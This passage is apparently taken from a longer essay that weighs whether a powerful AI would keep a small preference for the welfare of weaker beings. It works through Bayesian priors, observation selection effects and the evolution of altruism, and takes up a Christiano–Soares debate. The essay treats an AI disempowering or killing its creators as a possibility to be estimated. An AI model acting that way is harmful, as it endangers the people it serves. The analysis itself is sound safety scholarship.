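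### Where should the prior start?

The sceptic's prior of one in 1,000 was invented. Christiano and his opponents disagree about whether anyone has good grounds for a prior like that, or for a much lower one.

The argument for a very low prior is that a mind could want any of a seemingly endless number of things, and kindness to existing weak creatures is only one of them. A mind could instead want to arrange pebbles in heaps of prime size or preserve one particular shade of green. If minds acquired their goals at random from all these possibilities, almost none would be kind, and the proportion could easily be far below one in a trillion. Christiano associated this argument with Yudkowsky, whose usual example of an arbitrary goal was making as many small squiggles as possible.

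Christiano's first reply was that the one mind we have observed is more than one-millionth kind. Suppose a sceptic is 99.9999 percent sure that only one mind in a trillion is even slightly kind, and gives the remaining one chance in a million to a theory that a tenth of minds are. If she treats humans as a random draw, the observation favours the second theory by a Bayes factor of 100 billion, and she should end up about 99.999 percent sure of it. To still believe that kindness is so rare, she would need to have started out even more confident, or have a reason to think humans are not a fair sample.

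Christiano's second reply was that the low prior, which treats kindness as extremely rare, was a poorly grounded guess about the space of possible minds and weaker evidence than even a single observation. An animal that spends a millionth of its resources on the weak loses almost nothing, so natural selection does little to remove the habit. Whether the habit exists will depend mostly on how genomes build brains and on which preferences brains tend to develop when several would serve equally well. Nobody knows much about this for human brains, let alone for all possible ones.

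This reply is a stronger argument against confidence than for kindness being common. If nobody knows what brains tend to develop, nobody knows whether they tend to develop kindness. Christiano seems to have accepted this, since he wrote that he had no idea under what conditions evolved life would be kind. But someone that uncertain should give a fair amount of probability to kindness being common, and the human case can then raise that probability.

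His third reply was that minds want many things at once. Humans have a jumble of preferences that vary between people and within each person, and every extra preference is another chance at a kind one. If a mind had 1,000 separate preferences of equal weight, each with one chance in 1,000 of being kind, the chance that at least one was kind would be about 63 percent. A single kind preference would make up a thousandth of what the mind cares about.

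This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on the chance assigned to each preference. If that chance were one in a billion, 1,000 preferences would give the mind only about one chance in a million of being kind at all. The preferences also have to be fairly independent, because a mind whose 1,000 preferences all came from the same source might be no more likely to be kind than a mind with one. So a messy set of desires makes slight kindness more likely, but someone who thinks kindness is one arbitrary goal among trillions can assign each desire a similarly tiny chance of being kind.

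In the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the 2023 essay that began the dispute, Soares tried to restate Christiano's reasoning and asked whether he had it right. In his restatement, humans are the only minds we have seen, and they turned out to care a little about what other creatures want, so perhaps we should start with about a 50 percent chance that this will happen again. Someone could argue that human kindness depended on particular details of human history and lower the estimate to 10 percent, but such arguments shouldn't be able to lower it to 0.1 percent, especially when the claim concerns only very weak preferences. Soares did not hold this view himself.

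Lowering an estimate from 50 percent to 10 percent takes evidence with a Bayes factor of 9 against kindness, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes a factor of 999. A plausible story about how human kindness depended on historical accidents might justify a factor of 9, but people can invent such stories for almost any trait, including traits that turn out to be common. To justify a factor of 999, we would have to be nearly 1,000 times as likely to find such a story if kindness is rare as if it is common, and very few arguments about the evolution of behaviour are that reliable.

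The starting figure is more open to attack. In Soares's wording, the 50 percent already takes the human case into account, so anyone who starts there and then raises it because humans are kind counts humans twice. It is also only a rough guess. A person with the prior Beta(1, 2), whose average is one third, would reach exactly 50 percent after observing one kind species, but a person with Beta(1, 99) would reach only 2 percent. Getting from there to 0.1 percent takes a further factor of about 20, which is much easier to argue for than the drop from 50 percent. Christiano's conclusion therefore depends on his second reply, that nobody is entitled to be as sure that kindness is rare as a person with Beta(1, 99) is.

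### Why not five fingers?

Humans also have five fingers on each hand. If observing one kind species makes the next species two-thirds likely to be kind, the same calculation seems to make it two-thirds likely to have five fingers on each hand. Few people would accept this, so the calculation must leave out something they know about fingers.

It leaves out the number of alternatives. In "five fingers or some other number", the second answer covers many possibilities. Suppose someone treats every number from zero to ten as a separate possibility and begins with no preference among the eleven. After seeing one five-fingered species, he should give a probability of one in six that the next species has five fingers. This differs from the earlier result only because he divided the possibilities more finely.

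A sceptic can likewise replace "kind or unkind" with a list of 1,000 attitudes that a strong species could take towards weak ones, such as ignoring them, collecting them or breeding them for their looks. If she starts by treating these as equally likely, observing one kind species raises the probability of kindness only to about 0.2 percent. Another participant in the discussion defended the coarser division. He agreed that nobody should start with a 50 percent chance that random aliens eat ice cream, because humans picked that example out of their own history. But he thought it was reasonable to treat kindness as a yes-or-no question, because every evolved species might ask whether a new mind will be kind before building an AI.

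That doesn't make a yes more likely, though it may be a good reason to ask about kindness. Every species might also want to know whether a comet is about to hit its planet, but none should start with an estimate of 50 percent.

Knowing what causes a trait is a better guide to whether other species will have it. Some of the earliest four-limbed animals had seven or eight digits on a limb, and the number settled at five in the ancestors of those alive today. Horses have since gone down to one. Nothing about holding a tool requires exactly five fingers, so it would be surprising if tool users elsewhere had the same number. It would be much less surprising if they had some organ that can grip, because it is hard to see how a species could make complicated tools without one. The human hand has five fingers and can grip, but people have reason to expect only the grip in other tool-using species.

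Soares and Christiano disagree about which of these kindness resembles. On Soares's view, the human version of kindness is like having five fingers. He thought there were very many ways to care about the preferences of weak agents, and that humans had ended up with one particular version because of their history. He could believe that a simple version, such as granting wishes within a budget, might turn up repeatedly. He was far more doubtful about the human version, which he described as doing right by other creatures in an intuitively reasonable way, and he suspected that Christiano thought it simpler or more natural than it is.

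Another participant thought that doing right by someone could be fairly simple. He said that what he means by doing right by a person is whatever that person would mean by doing right by him. This rule doesn't need a long list of human details, because the other creature supplies them. If minds can easily arrive at such a rule, kindness is more like the ability to grip. But few minds may adopt the rule even though it is short, and the opposite rule, doing whatever the other creature would hate, is just as short.

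The definition of kindness supports Christiano's view here because it doesn't specify how the stronger agent should work out what weak agents want. A broad trait is safer to generalise from one lineage than a narrow one, just as "has some organ that can grip" is safer than "has five fingers".

Even for the broad trait, we can't tell from the human case how far to project it. Suppose that on one theory most intelligent species are slightly kind, and on another only those whose young need years of care are. Humans belong to both groups. If the two theories make human kindness equally likely, the Bayes factor between them is 1, and observing that humans are kind should not change the odds a person gives them.

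## Whether the observation is biased by who makes it

A calculation that treats humans as a random draw from all intelligent species can go wrong because humans are the ones doing it. Humans chose kindness as the trait to ask about, defined it, and had to exist to do either. Each of these facts could bias the result, and not all in the same direction.

### The Texas sharpshooter

Christiano considered the objection that people reason about kindness like a Texan who shoots at a barn, paints a target around the bullet hole and claims to be a marksman. They notice that they are somewhat kind, and then ask how many other minds share the trait. Creatures elsewhere might notice their own habit of humming at dusk and ask the same question about it, and every species might wrongly conclude that its quirks are common.

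Christiano replied that this objection would be fair if the question were about art. Humans are interested in art because they make it, and a species without art would probably never wonder whether its AI will make art. But any species about to build a powerful AI has reason to wonder whether the AI will kill it or be kind to it. Both kind and unkind species would therefore ask the question, and the unkind ones would have to count themselves as evidence against kindness.

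The objection is weaker than it seems, even for a trait like art. Suppose there are 10,000 possible traits, of which 100 each occur in 90 percent of species and the other 9,900 each occur in 1 percent. An average species will have 90 of the common traits and 99 of the rare ones. If one of its members picks a trait at random from those 189, the chance that it is common is 48 percent. For a trait picked at random from all 10,000, the chance is 1 percent. So having a trait is evidence that it is common, even for someone who chose the trait because she has it. But if she started from even odds, as if common and rare traits were equally numerous, she would wrongly end up 99 percent sure that the trait is common.

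The bias is worse if people pick traits because they set humans apart. Someone listing what is remarkable about humans will mention music sooner than breathing, and traits that stand out on one planet are probably rarer than average on others. Christiano denied that people had chosen kindness because humans are notable for it.

Even an unkind species would have reason to ask his question. Intelligent hunters with no concern for anything weaker than themselves would still want to survive, so if they thought about building something stronger, they would want to know what it would do with them once it no longer needed them. If they looked to their own conduct for a clue, they would have reason to worry.

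They might frame the question differently, though. A species that has never spared anything it could benefit from eating may take it for granted that the strong use the weak, and ask only whether it can keep the AI under control or make itself permanently useful. A species whose members don't mind dying might not ask at all. But either species would contain intelligent observers, and humans could have been such a species. Its unkindness would be a fact about the one known case even if none of its members found it interesting. So Christiano's reply largely answers the charge that people rigged the question, though it doesn't establish which prior to start from.

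The threshold for kindness does look as if it was chosen afterwards to fit humans. Christiano set it at a millionth of resources because he thought humans safely exceed that. A species that gave the weak only a billionth of its resources might have set the threshold at a trillionth and also passed it. This barely weakens his argument, because he was disputing the confident claim that an AI would give less than a trillionth, and either species would be a counterexample to the idea that minds always give so little.

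### A definition that only humans fit

People can also define kindness so closely around the human version that almost no other species would qualify. Suppose "kindness" meant feeling pity at the sight of suffering, feeling it more strongly for creatures with large eyes, and three further details of human psychology. If another species had one chance in five of sharing each detail, independently of the others, only one species in 3,125 would share all five. Humans would have all five because they based the definition on themselves. This bias makes kindness look rarer than it is, whereas the Texas sharpshooter fallacy makes a trait look more common.

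Soares's view that humans have only one of many possible versions of kindness is open to this criticism, at least in part. Even if he is right that an AI would probably end up with a different version, how much this matters depends on what weak creatures would lose by the difference. A species might feel no pity but value, for its own sake, a rule of leaving a thousandth of every river to the fish already in it, in whatever state the fish seem to prefer. A psychologist looking for human compassion in this species would find none, but the species would still meet the definition of kindness, and the fish would do fairly well.

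A definition can also be too loose. If kindness were defined only by which creatures survive, a species that never notices weaker creatures would count as kind because it leaves many of them alone. One way to check for both errors is to imagine another species writing the definition. If aliens thought that kindness meant sharing one's memories with the weak, they would conclude that humans have none. People would reply that the aliens had mistaken a local custom for kindness in general, and the aliens could say the same to a human who insisted that kindness requires pity.

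The broad definition passes this check better than the narrow one, but learning that broad kindness is common is also less reassuring. A mind could meet the definition by granting people's wishes so clumsily that they end up worse off, as Soares feared. Anyone who uses the broad definition to argue that kindness is common shouldn't switch to the human version when describing what meeting a kind mind would be like.

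### Who is around to ask

The philosopher Nick Bostrom studies observation selection effects, biases that arise because there must be an observer to have the evidence. Such a bias would remain even if people had chosen the question and the definition perfectly. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, introduces them with an analogy from the physicist Arthur Eddington. A man catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. He can't conclude that the pond has no smaller fish if his net can't catch them. The physicist Brandon Carter had stated the underlying idea in general terms in 1974. *Cosmic Fine Tuning and the Multiverse Hypothesis* (2012) quotes his statement that the conditions observers need in order to exist restrict what they can expect to observe.

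The fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth doesn't show that it evolves on most similar planets, because however rarely it evolves, anyone who asks will come from a planet where it did. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Bostrom imagines humans contacting every intelligent being in the cosmos by telepathy and asking whether intelligent life had evolved on their planets too. They would all say yes, and humans would learn nothing about the planets where nobody was there to reply. He adds that the existence of humans would still count against a theory on which intelligent life was unlikely to arise anywhere at all.

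Astronomers have worked through a related case. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming cool enough for it, and many scientists have taken this as a sign that life begins easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, asked how strong a sign it is. After life began, evolution took nearly four billion years to produce creatures that wonder about life on other planets. If it always takes about that long, such creatures can exist on a planet as old as the Earth only if life began there early, however rarely life begins.

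Spiegel and Turner compared two extremes. If life begins very easily, an early start is almost certain. If life begins only by rare luck, but did begin in time for humans to evolve, it was equally likely to begin at any moment in the available period, so the probability that it began as early as it did is the fraction of the period that had passed by then. The Bayes factor in favour of life beginning easily is therefore roughly the available period divided by the time life took to appear.

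In their optimistic case, intelligence can evolve in as little as a billion years after life begins. That leaves about 3 billion years for life to start, and it took only 0.2 billion, which gives a factor of 15. In a more conservative case, intelligence needs at least 3.1 billion years, which leaves only 0.9 billion for life to start. The earliest firm evidence of life comes after 0.8 billion years, so the factor is about 1.1. They could reach a factor of 300 only by supposing that life began within 10 million years, for which they knew of no direct evidence. Their conclusions also depended heavily on the prior. The estimated rate at which life begins was high when they spread the prior evenly over possible rates, and low when they spread it evenly over possible waiting times.

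Later work has been more optimistic about how easily life starts. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, accepted that the selection effect was a problem but concluded that life would probably arise again if Earth's history were rerun, though intelligence might not. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) claims that the evidence for a rapid start is now strong.

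These arguments can avoid the selection effect because they use dates as well as the fact that life exists. Nobody knows when kindness first appeared among human ancestors, or whether it had to appear by a certain time, so a comparable calculation isn't possible.

The selection effect doesn't apply equally to every trait. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, use the example of echolocation, which bats use to find their way by listening for echoes. Suppose it occurs either on 1 percent of planets with observers like us or on all of them, and both theories seem equally likely at first. Humans could have evolved with or without echolocating bats, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the second theory 100 times as likely as the first. Nervous systems don't provide the same evidence, because any species that asks about them must have something similar, however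 improbable their evolution was. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) similarly argues that only evolutionary steps outside our own ancestry can be evidence of what is likely on other planets.

Human kindness arose within our own ancestry, so our observation of it may be biased. But a trait can be part of human history without being necessary for asking questions. Having five fingers is an example.

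### Does a civilization need kindness?

A species probably needs language, knowledge that builds up over generations, and some kind of science before it can wonder how common kindness is. A human child learns to talk over years, from adults who answer its questions and put up with its mistakes. Scientists publish results that strangers can use and train students who will outlive them. It is hard to see how a population could develop all this if everyone lied and stole whenever it was safe.

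However, most of this requires only cooperation or care for relatives. Parents who teach their children are helping their own descendants, and a scientist who publishes may want to be famous. *Response to nostalgebraist*, an essay partly about whether AI systems could cooperate without compassion, gives the example of companies, which don't care about their partners' profits for their own sake but routinely work together using contracts, collateral, audited accounts and enquiries about each other's record. The essay also mentions highly capable sociopaths, one of whom became head of research at a major American university.

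The company example is less convincing as a model of a whole civilization. Most people who work for companies, and most judges who enforce contracts, have ordinary human sympathies. The essay concedes that contracts can't perfectly replace altruism, since partners without it have to call in lawyers whenever something changes. It also notes that in countries without reliable enforcement, business partners share drinks and meet each other's families before signing anything. The first farmers had no courts to enforce their agreements, so goodwill may have mattered most in early civilization.

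But goodwill towards a partner isn't kindness in the defined sense, because a partner can reward and punish. A species could be honest with everyone who might repay it and still clear a forest without considering the animals that live there. Neither language nor science seems to require concern for powerless creatures.

Kindness might still be more common among species that ask questions if it tends to accompany a trait needed for asking them. Suppose language requires a long childhood, and species that look after their young for many years also tend to become fond of other small creatures. Kind lineages would then be overrepresented among those that produce scientists, even if kindness contributed nothing to science.

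Selection could also favour unkind species. A ruthless species might be quicker to take over a planet and get rid of its rivals. Humans have caused many extinctions, and Shulman and Bostrom count those of all the other hominids among them. If ruthlessness is an advantage, unkind species are overrepresented among the species that ask how common kindness is, and it is more surprising that humans are kind. It seems reasonable to think that selection mildly favours kindness, but the case that a species must be kind to ask the question is weak.

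### How much selection weakens the evidence

Suppose there are a million intelligent lineages. On one theory, 90 percent of them are kind, and on another, 1 percent are. If humans were a random draw from these lineages, their kindness would favour the first theory by a Bayes factor of 0.9 divided by 0.01, or 90.

Now suppose that one kind lineage in 100 eventually produces members who can ask how common kindness is, but only one unkind lineage in 10,000 does. On the first theory, 9,000 of the 900,000 kind lineages produce askers, and so do 10 of the 100,000 unkind ones. On the second theory, 100 kind lineages and 99 unkind ones produce askers. If we treat humans as a random draw from the asking lineages, the probability that they are kind is 99.9 percent on the first theory and 50.3 percent on the second. The Bayes factor falls from 90 to about 2. A person who began with even odds would be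 67 percent confident of the first theory, instead of 99 percent.

The result depends on how much more likely a kind lineage is to produce askers than an unkind one.

| Kind lineages' chance of producing askers, relative to unkind lineages | Kind share of asking lineages if 90% of all lineages are kind | Kind share if 1% are kind | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 47% | 0.1% | about 470 |
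| Equal | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| 10 times | 98.9% | 9.2% | about 11 |
| 100 times | 99.9% | 50.3% | about 2 |
| 1,000 times | 99.99% | 91% | about 1.1 |

If only kind minds can ask the question, the factor is exactly 1, and by this reasoning the human case provides no evidence about how common kindness is.

Selection is much less help to someone who believes that kindness is extraordinarily rare. The earlier sceptic gave a one-in-a-million chance to the theory that a tenth of minds are kind, and otherwise believed that only one in a trillion is. She faced a Bayes factor of 100 billion in favour of the theory. If kind lineages are 100 times as likely to produce askers, the factor is still about 9 billion, and she should end up 99.99 percent sure that a tenth of minds are kind. A selection effect of this size can divide the factor by at most 100. To keep her original opinion, she would have to argue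 that unkind lineages almost never produce askers, which is a far stronger claim than that kindness makes askers more likely.

The conclusion also depends on which population is of interest. With a hundredfold selection effect, the human case is weak evidence about how many intelligent lineages are kind, but about half of the lineages that ask the question are kind even on the pessimistic theory. A strong selection effect is therefore good news for someone who cares only about species that can discuss the question, though later filters on which civilizations survive or spread could change the proportion again. This reassurance doesn't automatically extend to AI systems, which aren't evolved lineages.

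### Self-sampling and self-indication

The factor of 2 came from treating humans as a random draw from the asking lineages, and philosophers disagree about whether that is the right way to reason. It relies on the self-sampling assumption, which holds that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. The reference class is the group of observers one thinks it appropriate to compare oneself with. As Bostrom points out, the assumption doesn't imply that people were actually assigned to bodies by lottery.

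Its main alternative is the self-indication assumption, under which your own existence is evidence that many observers exist. Other things being equal, a theory with twice as many observers in your situation as another theory is twice as probable.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in a room and don't yet know its number. Under self-sampling alone, heads and tails are equally likely. Under self-indication, tails is 100 times as likely, because it creates 100 times as many people who might be you. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten. Everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 percent of people are if it landed tails. Under self-sampling alone,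 heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under self-indication, this cancels the earlier factor of 100 in favor of tails, and the odds return to even.

Self-indication has a similar effect on the kindness calculation. On the theory that 90 percent of lineages are kind, 9,010 lineages produce askers, compared with 199 on the theory that 1 percent are. If each asking lineage has about the same number of members, being an asker favours the first theory by a factor of about 45. Learning that your species is kind then contributes the factor of 2, and multiplying the exact figures gives 90. You can get the same answer faster by comparing the 9,000 kind asking lineages on the first theory with the 100 on the second. The strength of the selection effect doesn't change this ratio, since it multiplies both numbers equally.

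This works only because there are a million intelligent lineages on both theories. If there were 90 times as many on the theory that kindness is rare, both theories would predict the same number of kind askers, and self-indication would leave the odds between them unchanged.

Self-sampling leads to a strange conclusion about the future of humanity, known as the Doomsday argument. *Forecast for the Next Eon* traces it to Carter, who thought of it in the early 1980s but didn't publish it. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that you are among the first 200 billion. You were certain to be among them if the total is 200 billion, but had only a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is 200 trillion. So even if you had thought the smaller total only 1 percent likely, you should now think it about 91 percent likely. Many people find it absurd that a person could learn this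 from her place in the order of births, without any evidence about threats such as asteroids or weapons.

Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, describes still odder consequences. Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, billions of people will descend from them. Adam wants a deer for dinner without hunting, so the couple resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If no deer comes, they will be the first two people among billions, which is extremely improbable under self-sampling, so Adam can apparently expect a deer.

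The result of self-sampling also depends on the reference class, which in the kindness example contained only askers. If it contained the members of all million lineages, including those that never ask anything, and every lineage were the same size, self-sampling would compare 9,000 kind asking lineages in a million with 100 in a million, which again gives a factor of 90. So a person who accepts self-sampling can get a factor of 2 or 90 depending on whether she counts clever animals that will never do science as observers like herself, and there is no agreed rule for deciding this.

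Self-indication avoids the Doomsday argument because the extra weight it gives to theories with many people exactly cancels the extra weight the argument gives to theories with few. The physicist Ken Olum defended self-indication partly for this reason. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković replied that his defence fails and that a better theory of observation selection can avoid the Doomsday argument without self-indication.

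The usual objection to self-indication is that it makes people far too confident about matters they haven't investigated. Bostrom imagined physicists about to run an experiment to decide between two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A presumptuous philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true. Shulman and Bostrom give an example from evolution. Suppose other evidence made it a trillion trillion times more probable that intelligence is almost impossible to evolve than that it evolves easily. A believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't so hard to evolve. The kindness calculation has this problem in a milder form, since the factor of 45 in favour of common kindness applies before anyone has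 checked whether any human is kind.

Some defenders of self-indication accept these consequences, and Shulman and Bostrom recommend considering the results of both assumptions while the dispute continues. In the hundredfold case, a person might begin with one chance in ten that 90 percent of lineages are kind and nine chances in ten that 1 percent are. Her confidence in the first possibility would end up at 18 percent if she used self-sampling among askers and at 91 percent if she used self-indication. Both methods would give 91 percent if kind lineages were no more likely than unkind ones to produce askers. Whether they are more likely depends on what causes kindness and on whether the same causes help a species build a civilization.

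## Which causes of kindness are general

Some traits of life on Earth probably recur wherever life evolves, while others result from one-time accidents in Earth's history. In *Universal Biology*, Carlos Mariscal (2014) proposed a test to tell them apart without a second example of life. Under his test, a biological claim extends beyond Earth only if its justification uses principles of evolution and no contingent facts of Earth's history. Applying the test to biologists' several theories of why animals help each other gives some idea of which would hold for other intelligent species.

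### The genetic code and the photocopied poem

Mariscal illustrated the test with two claims in his chapter of Steven Dick's collection *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth* (2015). One is that all life uses the same genetic code, which matches 64 three-letter sequences in genes to the 20 amino acids that make up proteins. This is true on Earth, apart from small variations. Francis Crick argued in 1968 that the code became fixed in an ancestor of everything now alive, because any later change would have altered many proteins at once. By one estimate, the code is more robust than 99.97 percent of the alternatives, but thousands of others would do equally well. Life elsewhere would have a different history, so we have no reason to expect it to use the same code.

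The other claim is that hereditary information is digital, meaning that it comes in discrete units like the letters of an alphabet. A poem copied letter by letter can stay legible far longer than one photocopied from the last photocopy each time, because specks build up on the photocopies until the page is unreadable, while someone who sees a smudged *e* can write a clean one. Mariscal expected digital heredity wherever life evolves because evolution needs inheritance to stay faithful over a huge number of generations, a reason that isn't specific to Earth.

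Cleland, who doubts that biologists can generalise from one example, objected that a scientist who knew only zebras might conclude that all mammals have hooves and stripes. Mariscal replied that the scientist could still work out why a zebra's legs and eyes suit its surroundings, and expect similar adaptations in creatures under similar pressures. He thought a claim could be no more general than the least general reason behind it, and that the conditions it depends on had to be likely to occur elsewhere.

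Without that last requirement, some claims would pass the test too easily. An "if" statement can be true on every planet even when its condition holds only on Earth. The main theories of altruism consist of such statements, each giving a mathematical condition under which helping spreads. The mathematics would be the same anywhere, so we need to know how often evolved species meet the condition. Mariscal was also looking for what life must be like, which is a stricter standard than Christiano needs, since a trait can be common without being necessary.

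### Relatives

A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives are likely to carry copies of it. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out the condition for this, now called Hamilton's rule. The gene spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the expected number of offspring the recipient gains and *c* is the expected number the helper loses. Relatedness, *r*, is the probability that the recipient has the same gene by descent. It is a half for full siblings, a quarter for half-siblings and an eighth for cousins.

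Suppose a helper loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 4. Helping a full brother is worth 2 units to the gene, so the habit spreads. Helping a half-brother is worth 1 unit, which breaks even, and helping a cousin is worth half a unit, which is a loss. Nowak (2006), in *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation*, quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who said he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. By Hamilton's rule, he would break even in both cases.

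*The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that Hamilton's rule, in its most general form, covers every case of natural selection, even when relatedness is zero. The rule would therefore hold on any planet with evolving life, but that alone tells us little about how much family affection to expect. Relatives also have to meet and be able to help each other in ways that benefit the recipient more than they harm the helper. An intelligent species whose eggs drifted away on ocean currents might have no family affection, because relatives might rarely meet.

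Most species that build civilizations probably live near some of their relatives, because their young have to learn from others. But how much care selection favours depends on how the species reproduces. Members of a clone have a relatedness of 1, and full sisters among ants, bees and wasps have a relatedness of three-quarters because of their unusual system of sex determination. It is reasonable to guess that other civilizations have some concern for relatives, but not that this concern is as strong or extends as far as it does in humans.

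### Partners and reputations

Unrelated people help each other a great deal, which kin selection can't explain. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* notes that human networks of cooperation are much broader than networks of kin. Reciprocal altruism (Trivers, *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, 1971) doesn't require shared genes, but it does require the same two individuals to keep meeting.

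Repeated meetings can sustain cooperation if the chance of another meeting, *w*, exceeds *c*/*b*, the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the partner. If the cost is 1 and the benefit is 4, two players who use tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move, each gain 3 units per meeting. A cheat who meets a tit-for-tat player gains 4 units the first time and nothing afterwards. When the chance of meeting again after each encounter is one in two, a pair meets twice on average, and tit-for-tat partners gain an average of 6 units each. When the chance is one in ten, they gain about 3.3, which is less than the cheat's 4. The two strategies gain the same amount when the chance is one in four, which equals *c*/*b*.

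This condition allows a population of cooperators to resist cheats. It doesn't explain how cooperation begins, because a lone tit-for-tat player among cheats loses a unit to each of them and gets nothing back.

Members of a species that builds bridges or telescopes must live long enough to deal with each other repeatedly, so this condition for reciprocity looks easy to meet. They would also need to tell partners apart, unless each deals with only one or a few others in its lifetime, an exception that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Biological Altruism* mentions. But *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* describes reciprocity as rare in most social animals other than humans, so living in groups is apparently not enough to produce it.

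Reciprocity can produce forgiveness, which looks a little like kindness. Two tit-for-tat players can keep retaliating against each other long after one accidental betrayal. A more generous version forgives a betrayal with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, which is three times in four in the running example. It does better when players make mistakes.

An even more robust strategy, called win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move if that move went well and changes it otherwise. If a player using it accidentally cheats someone who always cooperates, the cheating goes well, so the player keeps cheating. Selection for reciprocity can therefore favour exploiting anyone who never retaliates, including those who lack the power to.

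People also help strangers whom they will never meet again. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity*, summarize indirect reciprocity as "I help you and somebody else helps me." The helper earns a good reputation, and other people reward it. This requires the chance of knowing someone's reputation, *q*, to exceed *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the helper gives up and *b* is what the recipient gains. Suppose *c* is 1 unit and *b* is 4, and people help everyone except known cheats. A cooperator who gives and receives help once gains 3 units, while a cheat gains 4 whenever the other person hasn't heard about him. In a village where half of all encounters are with people who have heard, the cheat averages 2 units and would do better to cooperate, but in a city where only a tenth have heard, he averages 3.6 and does better by cheating.

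Nowak thought that full indirect reciprocity needs language, because people have to gossip about events that others did not see. It may therefore be uncommon among intelligent species as a whole. But civilizations probably need language, so reputations are likely to matter in most of them.

However, reputation doesn't reward helping every recipient. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated the evolution of norms about whom to help. The successful norm gave people a good reputation for helping those with good reputations and for refusing to help those with bad ones, and a bad reputation for helping those with bad ones. Recipients in such models can earn reputations because they also take turns as helpers, which a beetle never does.

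### Rival groups

Helping can also spread through competition between groups. Suppose two valleys have 100 inhabitants each. In the upper valley, 90 help their neighbours and 10 only accept help, while in the lower valley the numbers are reversed. Helpers in the upper valley raise 2 children each and freeloaders raise 2.2. In the lower valley, where people get less help, the figures are 1 and 1.2. In the next generation, the share of helpers falls from 90 to 89 percent in the upper valley and from 10 to 8 percent in the lower. But across both valleys it rises from 50 to 59 percent, because the upper valley has grown much faster.

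If the valleys stayed separate, freeloaders would eventually take over both. For the advantage to last, successful groups have to keep splitting and replacing others. In Nowak's simple model of this process, cooperation can evolve if *b*/*c* exceeds 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the maximum size of a group and *m* is the number of groups. With ten groups, the threshold is 3 if each has up to 20 members and 6 if each has up to 50, so a benefit four times the cost is enough only for the smaller groups. The formula assumes that selection is weak and that groups rarely split.

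The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson helped revive group selection in the 1990s, after most biologists had rejected it. The economist Samuel Bowles later argued that fighting between ancestral human groups was deadly enough to favour people who made sacrifices for their own side. Other intelligent species might well live in competing groups too. But the size of the groups, how often members moved between them and how often they fought depend on a species' particular history. These conditions would have been very different for a species whose ancestors lived in one enormous colony, or in small bands that seldom met.

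Competition between groups is also a poor explanation of kindness to outsiders. Bowles has argued that generosity within groups and hostility towards other groups evolved together, each making the other more useful. A species that evolved to cooperate mainly because of war might be very loyal to group members but merciless to outsiders.

### Helpless young

Parental care resembles kindness more closely than trade does, because it means responding to the wants of a creature with almost no power. A baby can't return a favour, spread gossip or fight for its group. Kin selection explains why parents provide this care, and can also explain help from other relatives. If a grandmother past childbearing gathers food that lets her daughter raise one more child, the help costs her no births. Her relatedness to her daughter is a half, so by Hamilton's rule the help is worth half a child of her own.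 The daughter's younger sister, if equally related to her, would gain from giving the same help only if it cost her less than half a child.

The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues that human mothers could not have raised such slow-growing children alone and relied on grandmothers, older children and other members of the group. On her account, babies who could win the attention of several adults were more likely to survive, and humans became unusually interested in what others think and feel. In *Rethinking the evolutionary theory of aging*, Lee proposes a formal theory in which selection for survival at a given age depends partly on how much an individual will still contribute to others. This can explain why members of a species live on after they stop reproducing, and why some species evolve long lives and low fertility.

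Long childhoods are plausibly common among civilizations, since a species that relies on accumulated knowledge has to pass it on. But the young could learn from each other, or from adults who teach well without any tenderness. Octopuses learn quickly, and most of them never meet their parents. Human newborns can't even cling to their mothers as young monkeys can. A species whose young could walk and feed themselves from the first day would have less need of adults who respond to helplessness. When unrelated adults share the work of raising young, they also need some other reason to help, such as repayment. So there is a stronger case for expecting patient teaching elsewhere than for expecting tenderness toward babies.

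### The beetle again

None of these theories directly explains why a woman would lift a beetle out of her bath. The beetle isn't a relative, can't repay her and belongs to no group that might defend hers, and nobody else is in the room. Relatedness, the chance of repayment and the chance that someone hears about the rescue are therefore all roughly zero, and zero can't exceed *c*/*b* however much the beetle gains. The theories explain cooperation, which here means help that tends to benefit the helper's genes, partners or group. Kindness, as defined here, covers creatures whose welfare brings no such benefit.

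Christiano's point that selection does little to remove a habit that barely reduces reproductive success depends partly on population size. As a rule of thumb, geneticists expect chance to outweigh selection when a trait's disadvantage is much smaller than one divided by the effective population size, which is roughly the number of breeding individuals, adjusted for factors such as unequal family sizes. A common estimate for ancestral humans is about 10,000, which puts the threshold at one in 10,000. A habit that reduced reproductive success by one in a million would be far below that, so it could survive for a very long time. In a breeding population of a billion, selection would act on it much more reliably.

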